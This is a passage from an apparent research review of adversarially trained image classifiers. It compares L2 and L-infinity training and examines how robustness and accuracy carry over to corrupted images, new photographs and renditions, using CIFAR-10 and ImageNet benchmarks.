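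If this matters, L2 training should help most with noise, perhaps especially impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels drastically. The evidence comes from comparing the L-infinity sweep by Sridhar and colleagues with an L2 network that Kireev and colleagues trained in a separate study. That network's L2 radius was 0.2, close to the L2 length of the largest perturbation allowed at an L-infinity radius of 1/255.

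| Training | Gaussian noise (%) | Frosted glass (%) | Frost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 1/255 | 80.6 | 75.5 | 85.8 |
| L-infinity, 3/255 | 84.6 | 80.4 | 82.7 |
| L2, 0.2 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 85.7 |

At equal perturbation length, the L2 network is clearly better on noise and frosted glass and no worse on frost. L-infinity training at 3/255 nearly matches it on noise but loses three points on frost. L2 training may thus improve tolerance of noise while losing less accuracy on other corruptions. However, part of the gap comes from other differences in training. The 1/255 network of Kireev and colleagues averages about 83.5% across all 19 corruptions, 1.7 points more than that of Sridhar and colleagues.

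The evidence from impulse noise is mixed. The L-infinity network that Yin and colleagues tested, trained at 8/255, is 82.8% accurate under shot noise but only 68.8% under impulse noise. The L2 network trained at a radius of 1 does slightly worse under shot noise (79.6%) and much better under impulse noise (75.0%), which fits the geometric explanation. But AdvProp, which trains on both unaltered images and L-infinity attacks, does better under impulse noise than L2 training at a radius of 0.05 (71.8% against 66.4%), while the two are nearly equal under shot noise (82.0% and 81.6%). The geometric explanation remains a conjecture, since nobody has compared the two norms on individual corruptions with everything else held equal.

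### Perceived difference

The L2 norm may also better reflect how different two images look. Turning one pixel of a black image white gives an L-infinity distance of 1, the same as turning the whole image white, while the L2 distances are 1.7 and 55.4. Kireev and colleagues took the small L2 advantage as a sign that an even better measure of perceived difference would help more.

Their figures for CIFAR-10-C show that L2 distance is itself a poor measure of a corruption's severity. The average L2 length of elastic distortion falls from 7.4 at the lowest severity to 4.8 at the highest. They compared L2 distance with LPIPS, a distance computed from a trained network's activations and fitted to human judgements of similarity. At the highest severity, fog is more harmful than brightening and has a much larger LPIPS distance (0.33 against 0.13), but a smaller L2 distance. LPIPS also follows error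 rates more closely than L2 distance does for every group of corruptions except noise.

Their own training method, a simplified form of adversarial training with LPIPS, raises accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 84.1%, which puts L-infinity, L2 and LPIPS in the order the explanation predicts. But the simplification lets the attacker change the network's inner layers directly, even in ways that no change to the image could produce, so the gain may come from disturbing those layers rather than from a better measure of perception. Fast PAT, an earlier method that stays closer to LPIPS, does worse than L2 training, with 80.6% in one of the paper's tables and 82.4% in another. The perceptual explanation of the L2 advantage is therefore also a conjecture.

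### An experiment to separate the explanations

One could train the same network on the same data in both norms, eight times at each of eight closely spaced radii. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points between repeated runs, the average difference between the norms at each radius would have a standard error of 0.1 points, small enough to detect a lead of 0.2 or 0.3. At the speed of Kireev and colleagues' small-radius training, all 128 runs would take about a week on one graphics processor.

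Explaining the L2 lead would then take more than one matched comparison. If unequal radii fully explain the lead, it should disappear when both attacks raise the loss by the same amount. If differences in clean accuracy fully explain it, it should disappear between networks that are equally accurate on the original images. If the lead remained in both comparisons, that would suggest the norm itself matters.

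One could test the geometric explanation by adding noise of a fixed L2 length, spread over the whole image in one test and concentrated in a few pixels in another. If the explanation is right, the lead of L2-trained models should grow as the noise becomes more concentrated. If perceived difference matters instead, the lead should depend on how different the corrupted images look to people, even when their L2 distances from the originals are equal.

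## Do robust models do better on new photographs?

Adversarial training in either norm prepares a network for altered pixels, and it helps mainly with noise and blur, which also alter pixels. CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10 instead contain uncorrupted photographs that differ from the training images in their objects, poses and backgrounds. There is no obvious reason why tolerance of small pixel changes should help with these differences.

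Croce and colleagues found that the more robust models were also more accurate on both sets. As with corruptions, this could be because those models were more accurate in general. To check, we can measure whether a robust model has positive effective robustness, meaning that it is more accurate on the new images than a standard model with the same clean accuracy on the original test set. Relative robustness measures whether the robust training improved accuracy on the new images, regardless of its effect on the original test set.

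### CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10

Many comparisons do not address this question. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), for example, ranks adversarially trained models against one another on all 90,000 CINIC-10 test images, 20,000 of which come from CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues compare how closely robust and standard models follow their respective lines, but a close fit does not show which line is higher.

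Published scores allow a rough comparison of robust and standard models on CIFAR-10.1. Wang and colleagues tested three robust vision transformers on it, and Recht and colleagues fitted a line that predicts a standard model's CIFAR-10.1 accuracy from its accuracy on the original test set. The line is too low for weak models. It predicts 0% for a model with 43% on the original test set, although guessing would give 10%. A weak model can therefore score above the line without being robust to anything. This may be why two classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), which had learned only from patterns that attacks exploit, scored above the line, with 44% and 55% on CIFAR-10.1.

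A line on a stretched accuracy scale avoids the flaw. Two of the standard models that Recht and colleagues measured went from 93.5% to 85.2% and from 98.4% to 95.5%. With $\Phi$ again the normal distribution function, the line through these two points is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)\approx1.03\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)-0.52$$

| Robust transformer | Original test set (%) | Straight line predicts (%) | Stretched line predicts (%) | Measured on CIFAR-10.1 (%) |
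|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adversarial training | 85.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| Sparse | 82.6 | 66.9 | 67.4 | 70.0 |
| LoRA | 79.5 | 61.7 | 63.0 | 66.5 |

All three models lie above both lines, by 1.8 to 3.5 points on the stretched scale. The margin of error for a single score on 2,000 images is about two points, and the three scores are not independent, because the models share a starting network and a test set. That network was also pretrained on ImageNet, while most of the standard models were trained only on CIFAR-10, so pretraining could explain the lead just as well as robustness. The lead is also small compared with the drop of roughly 17 points that full adversarial training probably causes for this transformer on CIFAR-10.1.

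A second rough comparison instead favours a model that does not resist attacks. CARD-Deck, an ensemble of compressed networks trained to withstand corruptions, has only 1.0% robust accuracy. Its scores in the tables of Li and colleagues and on the RobustBench website imply an average of about 74.2% on the four sets of new images, which include CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10. The best L2 model averages 71.6%. CARD-Deck is also 0.8 points more accurate on the original test set. Judging by the difference between the L2 and L-infinity versions of the same recipe, that would account for about one point of its lead, leaving about 1.5 points. In the pair with equal clean accuracy described earlier, the non-robust model leads by a similar amount (71.2% to 69.9%). Neither comparison shows that robustness does harm, because artistic renditions make up a quarter of these averages and both non-robust models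 had special training.

*Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) provides the one direct comparison on CINIC-10. It takes a standard and a robust ResNet-50, both trained on CIFAR-10, and refits only their last layer on the ImageNet part of CINIC-10. The standard network then reaches 84% and the robust one 80%. The paper mainly argues that robust networks are a better starting point for new tasks, and it presents this case as an exception because the two datasets are so similar. Refitting removes some of the effect of the shift, so the result reflects how useful the networks' earlier training was more than how accurate they would be on the new images without refitting.

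### 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues ran a far larger test on ImageNet, evaluating 204 existing models under 213 conditions, for a total of about a billion predictions. They used 78 standard models to establish the expected accuracy under each shift, then measured how far the other models departed from it. The other models included networks trained adversarially, with special image alterations, or on much more data.

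Several of the shifts involve only unaltered photographs. Recht and colleagues collected ImageNetV2 as a new sample by repeating the original ImageNet procedure, so it is the counterpart of CIFAR-10.1. ObjectNet shows objects rotated, against unusual backgrounds and from odd viewpoints. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust consist of single frames from videos. For standard models, accuracy on the original test set predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly ($r^2=1.00$), and only somewhat less well on ObjectNet and ImageNet-Vid-Robust (0.95 each) and on YTBB-Robust (0.83).

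If robustness to synthetic changes carried over, the models with high effective robustness under corruptions or attacks should also have it on new photographs. Taori and colleagues computed the correlations across the non-standard models:

| New photographs | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
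| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2, while robustness to attacks accounts for practically none.

Correlations can also be low because there is little variation to explain, and ImageNetV2 has very little, so the individual scores are more informative. The twelve adversarially trained models in the testbed have effective robustness between −0.45 and +1.35 points, averaging about +0.2. Standard models scatter around the line by up to a point in either direction. Only one of the twelve falls outside that range, a ResNet-50 trained at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, and it classifies just 47.9% of the original test images correctly, 28 points fewer than a standard ResNet-50. Adversarially trained models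 are thus about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as other models with the same clean accuracy.

The correlations with corruption robustness are higher on the video frames, but they do not necessarily mean that one causes the other. For example, Taori and colleagues tested a network trained on images with altered colour saturation. Such images lowered its accuracy by only 1%, compared with 12% for an ordinary network. On neighbouring video frames, however, its accuracy fell by 18%, almost as much as the ordinary network's 19%.

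They conclude that current robustness methods offer "little to no improvement" on natural shifts. The attacks in these tests were fairly mild (L-infinity radii of 0.5/255 and 2/255, and L2 radii of 0.1 and 0.5). This hardly weakens the conclusion for adversarial training, because the ImageNetV2 scores of adversarially trained models do not depend on any attack.

### Neighbouring video frames

Adversarially trained models do have an advantage when the change between images is small. Taori and colleagues test this with one central frame from each video and up to 20 neighbouring frames that people judged similar to it. A model gets credit for a video only if it classifies all these frames correctly, so its score depends on the worst frame. They compare that score with accuracy on the central frames alone. The frames are unaltered, but testing a model on the worst of several nearly identical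 frames resembles an attack much more than testing it on a new photograph does.

The adversarially trained models have an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. Resistance to attack is a good predictor of effective robustness on these two datasets, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.70.

Relative robustness is still negative. Among the ResNet-50s, which have a standard version for comparison, adversarial training lowers worst-frame accuracy by an average of 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second. This group differs slightly from the one behind the 6.7-point figure, and its effective robustness averages 4.3 points on the first set and 3.9 on the second. A robust network's answer changes less often from frame to frame, but it is more often wrong on the central frame. The gain would matter to someone who needs stable answers on video,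 but only if they can accept the lower accuracy.

### Paintings, toys and other renditions

The clearest exception is ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained model in the testbed of Taori and colleagues has an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and a relative robustness of 5.7, so it is more accurate on ImageNet-R than a standard version of the same model. The model also uses feature denoising, extra layers that smooth the values inside the network, so adversarial training may not account for all of the gain.

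Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) introduced ImageNet-R in *The Many Faces of Robustness* and found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on it. The table shows their ResNet-50 accuracy in percent, converted from error rates. The first column is for ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Ordinary pictures | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1 | 36.1 |
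| L-infinity, 4/255 | 74.9 | 31.4 |
| AugMix | 92.9 | 41.1 |
| DeepAugment | 92.5 | 42.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0 | 46.8 |

(DeepAugment passes training images through an image-processing network whose weights and internal values have been deliberately disturbed.)

The adversarially trained network loses 43.5 points between the two sets, compared with 56.0 for the standard network, but it starts 17 points lower and still ends up behind. Its low starting point probably explains the disagreement. The network came from a study of fast, single-step adversarial training. Other robust ResNet-50s keep more of their accuracy and do gain on ImageNet-R, as the next comparison shows.

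### Do synthetic gains carry over after all?

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote partly in reply to an early version of Taori and colleagues' work, and they reject its general conclusion. Their evidence mostly concerns training on altered images rather than adversarial attacks. DeepAugment and AugMix together raise accuracy on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points while leaving accuracy on ordinary pictures almost unchanged, so accuracy on ordinary pictures cannot explain the gain. They also collected 1,000 photographs that were blurry when taken. Every method that helped against the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, which is good evidence that artificial blur is a fair substitute for real blur.

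The gains largely disappeared on the other two datasets. One consists of shopfront photographs from Google StreetView. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures from North America misclassified 27.2% of new pictures from there and 56.7% of pictures from France. AugMix lowered the French figure to 55.4%, while DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. The other dataset contains clothing seen at different sizes, angles and degrees of occlusion, and most improvements on it only matched improvements on unshifted images.

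The two groups' measurements agree more than their conclusions do. In the final version of their study, Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models. They found that the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix has an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R but −0.1 on ImageNetV2. Among models with robustness methods other than adversarial training, robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R. Gains in robustness to synthetic corruptions thus carry over to some natural shifts, mainly those that change texture or sharpness. They do not seem to carry over to a fresh sample of photographs, and the reply contains no evidence that gains from adversarial training in particular carry over.

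### The same network with and without attacks

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, provide the matched comparison that the CIFAR-10 studies mostly lack. Their benchmark, ARES-Bench, covers 55 ImageNet models, and for eleven networks it includes both a standard version and one that they trained against L-infinity attacks of radius 4/255. These are four of the eleven, with accuracy in percent before and after the change to adversarial training:

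| Network | Original test set | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 → 66.1 | 63.3 → 53.0 | 17.9 → 9.1 | 35.4 → 40.3 |
| ConvNext-S | 83.2 → 76.1 | 72.5 → 63.8 | 25.3 → 15.8 | 49.6 → 53.7 |
| Swin-S | 83.2 → 75.8 | 72.1 → 63.3 | 24.7 → 15.3 | 44.9 → 52.5 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 → 73.4 | 61.6 → 60.4 | 13.2 → 12.7 | 32.8 → 50.7 |

(ConvNext is a modern convolutional network. Swin, like ViT, is a vision transformer.)

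All eleven networks get worse on both ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, by an average of 7.9 and 7.7 points respectively. Ten of the eleven improve on ImageNet-R, and the average gain is 7.0 points. Liu and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within a given architecture.

However, they compare plain accuracy, so the trade-off they report includes the general loss of accuracy that adversarial training causes. On ImageNetV2, that general loss explains the whole drop. From the weakest standard model in their tables to the strongest, accuracy on ImageNetV2 rises by about 1.15 points for every point gained on the original test set. Adversarial training lowers original accuracy by 6.8 points on average. At the same rate, accuracy on ImageNetV2 should fall by 7.8 points, which is almost exactly what they measured.

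Their tables also include robust and standard models with nearly equal accuracy on the original test set. Each cell lists the robust model first.

| Robust / standard network | Original test set (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 / VGG19 | 72.4 / 72.2 | 60.0 / 59.7 | 13.0 / 13.4 | 47.2 / 27.6 |
| Swin-S / ViT-B | 75.8 / 75.8 | 63.3 / 61.6 | 15.3 / 13.2 | 52.5 / 32.8 |
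| ConvNext-S / ResNet-50 | 76.1 / 75.9 | 63.8 / 63.3 | 15.8 / 17.9 | 53.7 / 35.4 |
| ConvNext-B / ResNet-101 | 77.1 / 77.3 | 64.9 / 65.7 | 16.5 / 19.1 | 56.8 / 38.7 |
| ConvNext-L / ResNet-152 | 78.1 / 78.2 | 66.2 / 66.9 | 17.7 / 20.0 | 59.4 / 40.5 |

On ImageNetV2 the differences are small, and neither the robust nor the standard models lead consistently. On ObjectNet the robust ConvNexts trail by two to three points, but the robust Swin-S leads by about as much, so the designs may matter more than the training. On ImageNet-R the robust models lead by 18 to 20 points in every pair. Design could account for part of that lead but is unlikely to explain all of it, since nearly every robust network also beats the standard version of the same network there.

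Liu and colleagues link the gain on renditions to spatial frequency. They blurred each image with filters of increasing strength and recorded how much fine detail a network needed to keep classifying it correctly. On their scale, a standard ResNet-50 needs detail up to 32.1 on average and a robust one only up to 22.8, and the difference runs in the same direction for all fourteen networks they compared. Cartoons and sculptures keep an object's outline but lose its usual texture, so a network that relies on coarse shape should classify them more accurately. Relying on shape does not help when the object appears from an unfamiliar angle. On a set of deliberately awkward viewpoints, adversarial training lowers ResNet-50's accuracy from 12.5% to 7.5%.

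They single out ViT as the exception to the trade-off because adversarial training raises ViT-B's average over their ten test sets from 35.8% to 39.1%. The gains come from renditions, sketches, stylized pictures and synthetic corruptions. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and images from awkward viewpoints, the robust ViTs are less accurate than the standard ones, and the same is true of every other network in the comparison.

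### Pretraining on more data

Taori and colleagues found that only training on more data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and uneven. Networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained about 1.5 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and one trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google images gained nothing (−0.2). Quantity alone did not seem to be the cause, because effective robustness stayed the same whether they trained networks on all of ImageNet or on as little as a thirty-second of it.

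Liu and colleagues compare two versions of eight networks, one pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images, and one adversarially trained. The pretrained version is more accurate on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet in all eight cases, and on ImageNet-R in seven. ConvNext-L, for instance, scores 30.6% on ObjectNet after pretraining and 17.7% after adversarial training. On ImageNet-R, it scores 64.2% and 59.4%. Someone who wants accuracy on unfamiliar pictures and does not expect an attacker would therefore do better with pretraining, even on the renditions in ImageNet-R, where adversarial training helps most.

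How much pretraining helps on renditions depends on the network and the data. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R by 1.1 points in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, and raised ConvNext-S's by 8.0 points in ARES-Bench. Pretraining on Instagram images raised a larger network's accuracy from 42.5% to 75.8%, but Instagram users post many pictures of drawings and toys, so the renditions may not have been a distribution shift for that network.

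Adversarial training does not always preserve the benefits of pretraining. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained a ViT-B starting from the image half of CLIP, which had learned from pictures and their captions. It was 69.0% accurate on a sample of 1,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures, while the same network adversarially trained from scratch reached 74.7%. Swin-B reached 77.5% when training started from ImageNet-21K weights and 76.6% from scratch, a difference well within the sampling error.

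## How much robustness to attack survives a shift, and can it be predicted?

A robust model may classify a foggy picture or a new photograph correctly and still fail once an attacker alters that picture slightly. To measure how often this happens, Li and colleagues attacked 706 models on shifted images as well as on the original test sets. Of these, 396 resist L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, 239 resist L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, and 56 resist L-infinity attacks on ImageNet. The other 15 resist corruptions or attacks outside these two norms. RobustBench and other published work supplied 187 of the models, and Li and colleagues trained the rest using 20 network designs and four versions of adversarial training. They then dropped the weakest models, which left 557.

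They attacked each model on four sets of new images and on images corrupted in one of 15 ways, each at five severities. The new images and the corrupted images each make up half of the shifted score. For CIFAR-10, the new images are the four sets described earlier, including CIFAR-10.1 and the ImageNet part of CINIC-10. For ImageNet, the four sets are ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong.

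The attack they used in place of AutoAttack could be too weak on shifted images. To check, they ran both attacks on ten models, with corruptions at the middle severity only. The two results under shift differed by at most 0.4 points. Projected gradient descent with 100 steps overestimated one model's robust accuracy under shift by 5.6 points.

### The size of the loss

| Models | Average loss (points) | Most robust model, original test set (%) | Same model under shift (%) | Share kept (%) |
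|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 18 | 70.7 | 44.4 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 | 85.0 | 60.8 | 72 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 27 | 59.8 | 23.6 | 39 |

The loss of robust accuracy varies widely between shifts. On average, L-infinity models for CIFAR-10 lose 30 points in fog, 32 on low-contrast images and 38 on artistic renditions, but only 8 or 9 under shot and Gaussian noise.

A model can lose robust accuracy in two ways. It may misclassify more images before any attack, or fewer of its correct answers may withstand one:

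$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times\text{share of correct answers that withstand attack}$$

Robust accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that survive attack. For the most robust L-infinity model, this is 93.2% × 75.9% = 70.7% on the original images and 76.0% × 58.4% = 44.4% under shift. Both factors fall by about a fifth. Clean accuracy on shifted images therefore makes a robust model look better than it is, because attacks also overturn a larger share of the answers it still gets right.

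Low contrast shows this most clearly. The trend lines of Li and colleagues imply that a model with these scores would classify about 53% of low-contrast images correctly but only about 22% correctly under attack, so fewer than half of its correct answers would hold. A likely reason is that the attacker's radius stays the same while the image's contrast falls. If a network gives the same answer at half contrast as at full contrast, a change of 8/255 to the low-contrast image has the same effect as a change of 16/255 to the original. Another of their trend lines implies that even on the original images, raising the radius from 8/255 to 12/255 would lower this model's accuracy under attack by about 20 points. The same reasoning applies to fog, which also shrinks the differences between pixels, but no experiment has isolated this effect.

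### Do more robust models lose more?

Li and colleagues write that more robust models lose more robustness, and conclude that progress on the original test set brings "diminishing returns" under shift. They compare the top and bottom models in their L-infinity table. The top model loses 26.3 points (their text gives 30, which does not match the table), and the bottom one loses 18.0, falling from 43.3% to 25.3%. But the top model loses a smaller share of its starting robustness, 37% compared with 42%.

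Both results follow from the straight line that they fitted to all their L-infinity models. If $x$ is robust accuracy on the original test set and $y$ robust accuracy under shift, both in percent, then

$$y\approx0.71x-5.23$$

A more robust model loses more points under the shift, because the loss, $x-y=0.29x+5.23$, grows with $x$. It also keeps a larger share of its original robustness, because $y/x=0.71-5.23/x$ grows with $x$ too.

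Along this line, each extra point of robustness on the original images comes with only 0.71 extra points under shift, whether the model starts at 40% or at 70%. If the gains shrank as robustness rose, the line would flatten towards the top. There may be a hint of this among the best models. Two with the same network design score 66.2% and 70.7% on the original images but only 42.7% and 44.4% under shift, a difference of 1.7 points where the line predicts 3.2. A single pair is too little evidence to establish that the line bends.

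The line also explains why Croce and colleagues could call robustness maintained while Li and colleagues describe a severe problem. Models close to a rising line keep roughly the same order under shift, even if they lose much of their robust accuracy. Their order on the original images is therefore mostly reliable for choosing between them, but a model with 70% robust accuracy on those images cannot be relied on to reach 70% on shifted ones.

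The average loss of 18 points understates the loss to expect from a leading model. The ten most robust L-infinity models lose between 23 and 26 points. On the fitted line, an 18-point loss corresponds to a model with about 44% robust accuracy, close to the bottom entry in the table.

### A collapse under noise

One model, trained with a method called HAT, departs sharply from the trend. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli developed HAT to improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy by reducing margins they regard as excessive. The model's robust accuracy falls by 46 points under Gaussian noise, 43 under impulse noise and 38 under shot noise, compared with average losses of 9, 12 and 8. Under Gaussian noise, it drops from 60.9% to about 15%, while the trend line predicts 46%.

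This would be hard to notice from the usual scores, as a comparison with another model in the same table shows. AWP is an adversarial training method that perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs.

| Model | Clean, original (%) | Clean, shifted (%) | Robust, original (%) | Robust, shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 88.1 | 69.4 | 60.9 | 35.1 |
| AWP | 88.2 | 69.8 | 60.1 | 38.2 |

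The first three scores are nearly the same. The fourth differs by only three points, because noise makes up three of the 15 corruptions and corruptions make up half of the average. HAT's excess losses of 31, 37 and 30 points on the three noises lower its overall score by $98/15/2\approx3.3$ points, which accounts for the whole gap.

Li and colleagues leave the cause open. They saw a similar but milder drop in a robust vision transformer and in models trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations. The L2 model trained with HAT shows no such weakness in its average, which falls from 76.1% to 53.4%, much like that of another small L2 network, which falls from 75.9% to 52.2%. Training with HAT therefore does not always lead to the collapse, and only a test on noisy images would reveal it.

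### How closely models follow a line

For each shift, Li and colleagues fitted one line to predict shifted clean accuracy from original clean accuracy, and another to do the same for robust accuracy. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation between models that each line explains. They took the values for standard models from Miller and colleagues.

| Shift | Standard models, clean | L-infinity models, clean | L-infinity models, robust | L2 models, clean | L2 models, robust |
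|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| CINIC-10, ImageNet part | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Shot noise | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Impulse noise | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Frosted glass | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| JPEG compression | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
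| Brightness | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Contrast | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Robust accuracy is at least as predictable as clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10. It is also predictable on ImageNet, where a linear fit explains 98% of its variation on the new images and 93% on the corruptions.

The change is greatest for noise. Clean accuracy on the original images explains 84% of the variation in accuracy under Gaussian noise among L-infinity models, but does not predict it among standard models. Li and colleagues attribute this to the protection from adversarial training. Noise badly reduces standard models' accuracy, by widely varying amounts. If adversarial training prevents most of this loss, it also removes most of the variation between models, and the differences that remain depend on their general accuracy.

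The results for contrast also fit this explanation, although Li and colleagues summarize their finding as a stronger correlation under corruptions in general. Adversarial training makes models more sensitive to low contrast, and under the contrast corruption the value for clean accuracy falls from 0.86 to 0.70 in L-infinity models and to 0.79 in L2 models.

### Stretched and unstretched axes

The comparison with standard models mixes two accuracy scales, because Miller and colleagues fit their lines to transformed accuracies, $\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc})$, while Li and colleagues use untransformed ones.

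This difference probably does not cause the improvement under noise. The transformation usually makes the points lie closer to a line, so it should favour the standard models. Most of the robust accuracies also lie between 20% and 70%, where the transformed scale is almost linear, so the transformation has little effect on them.

The choice of models matters more. The lines of Miller and colleagues hold for old and new methods alike, and changing the training time, the amount of training data or the size of a model moved it along the line and not off it. Even networks pretrained on ImageNet lay on the usual line when tested on CIFAR-10 and its variants. (Pretraining is therefore a less likely reason for the small lead of Wang and colleagues' robust transformers on CIFAR-10.1.)

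Most of the models in OODRobustBench come from one laboratory and a few related recipes. When Li and colleagues restricted their L2 analysis to published models, the fitted lines for CIFAR-10.1 remained just as precise, and the one for average robust accuracy under corruption explained 95% of the variation instead of 97%. But under Gaussian noise, $R^2$ fell from 0.76 to 0.26 for clean accuracy and from 0.94 to 0.45 for robust accuracy. The published group is small and covers a narrower range of scores, which by itself lowers $R^2$. However, its training methods are more varied, and these are the models people use. A prediction for a new method under noise is therefore much less certain than it appears from the full collection.

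Theory does not guarantee a line either. Standard results only limit the gap between accuracy on the original distribution $D$ and on the shifted one $D'$:

$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(f)-\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)|\le d(D,D')$$

Here $d$ is a distance between the distributions. Two models with equal original accuracy could lie anywhere within that limit. Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model with Gaussian data in which the correlation depends on how the shift changes the data's covariance (how much the input values vary, individually and together). This helps explain why Gaussian noise breaks the linear trend for standard models, but it concerns clean accuracy, not resistance to attack.

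### Clean accuracy does not predict robust accuracy

Using the robust-accuracy lines requires measuring robust accuracy on the original images. Clean accuracy on those images takes much less computation to measure, but on CIFAR-10 Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between it and robust accuracy under shift.

One model in their tables has lower clean accuracy than another (72.7% versus 84.4%) but higher robust accuracy under shift (31.8% versus 24.7%). The first model also has higher robust accuracy on the original images (49.9% versus 41.9%).

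The two kinds of accuracy come apart because some training choices trade one for the other. TRADES, a common version of adversarial training, minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(f(x),f(x+\delta))\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalizes answers that change under attack, and $\beta$ sets its weight. A larger $\beta$ usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, but more training data or a larger network can raise both. Among models that differ in all of these, high clean accuracy may reflect either a good model or a weak emphasis on robustness. Standard training is the extreme case of weak emphasis, with about 95% clean accuracy and no robustness for a shift to reduce. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found a weak correlation, possibly because the models there differ more in size and design, which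 tend to raise or lower both accuracies together.

### Predictions and the ceiling

The fitted line predicts a model's robust accuracy on a shift from its original robust accuracy. The table gives these predictions for the best L-infinity model in the benchmark, which has an original robust accuracy of 70.7%, and for a hypothetical model with 100%.

| Shift | Fitted line | Prediction at 70.7% | Prediction at 100% |
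|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | $0.82x-8.59$ | 49.4 | 73.4 |
| CINIC-10, ImageNet part | $0.61x-2.90$ | 40.2 | 58.1 |
| Artistic renditions | $0.25x-4.60$ | 13.1 | 20.4 |
| Gaussian noise | $0.68x+4.41$ | 52.5 | 72.4 |
| Brightness | $0.98x-2.69$ | 66.6 | 95.3 |
| Contrast | $0.39x-5.12$ | 22.5 | 33.9 |
| All new images | $0.64x-6.30$ | 38.9 | 57.7 |
| All corruptions | $0.79x-4.16$ | 51.7 | 74.8 |

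Averaging the last two rows gives about 45% for the best model, close to the measured 44.4%. The combined line is within about 1.5 percentage points of the measured value for 19 of the 20 L-infinity models that Li and colleagues list. HAT is the exception, about three points below. The fit is good, but it isn't an independent test because the line was fitted partly to these models.

For the robust vision transformers that Wang and colleagues published in 2026, the lines predict robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10 to within about two points, despite the different design and a different attack. The version with full adversarial training has 43.6% robust accuracy on the original images, so the lines predict 27.2% on CIFAR-10.1 and 23.7% on CINIC-10. The measured values are 25.1% and 22.5%. The LoRA version has 41.6% on the original images, so the predictions are 25.5% and 22.5%, and the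 measured values are 27.1% and 23.3%. The lines put the two versions in the wrong order on both test sets, so they are better at estimating a model's robust accuracy than at ranking two similar models.

The hypothetical perfect model would average 66% robust accuracy under shift, which Li and colleagues call the upper limit if the trend continues. The limit is 71% for L2 models and only 43% for ImageNet models. The ImageNet line for fog is especially flat. Its slope is 0.12, so a model with ten more points of robust accuracy on clear images would gain only about one point in fog. The most robust ImageNet model would have about 4% robust accuracy in fog.

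These limits are much less reliable than the predictions for existing models. The most robust L-infinity model is at 70.7%, so the last 29 points of the line have no data behind them. The limit also depends on the axes. On the transformed scale of Miller and colleagues, a line through the top and bottom L-infinity models is

$$\Phi^{-1}(y)\approx0.73\,\Phi^{-1}(x)-0.54$$

with $x$ and $y$ now written as fractions. Between 43% and 80%, its predictions differ from those of the straight line by less than two points. At 90% it predicts 66% under shift, against 59% on the straight line, and at 99% it predicts 88% against 65%. At 100% it predicts 100%, so the ceiling disappears.

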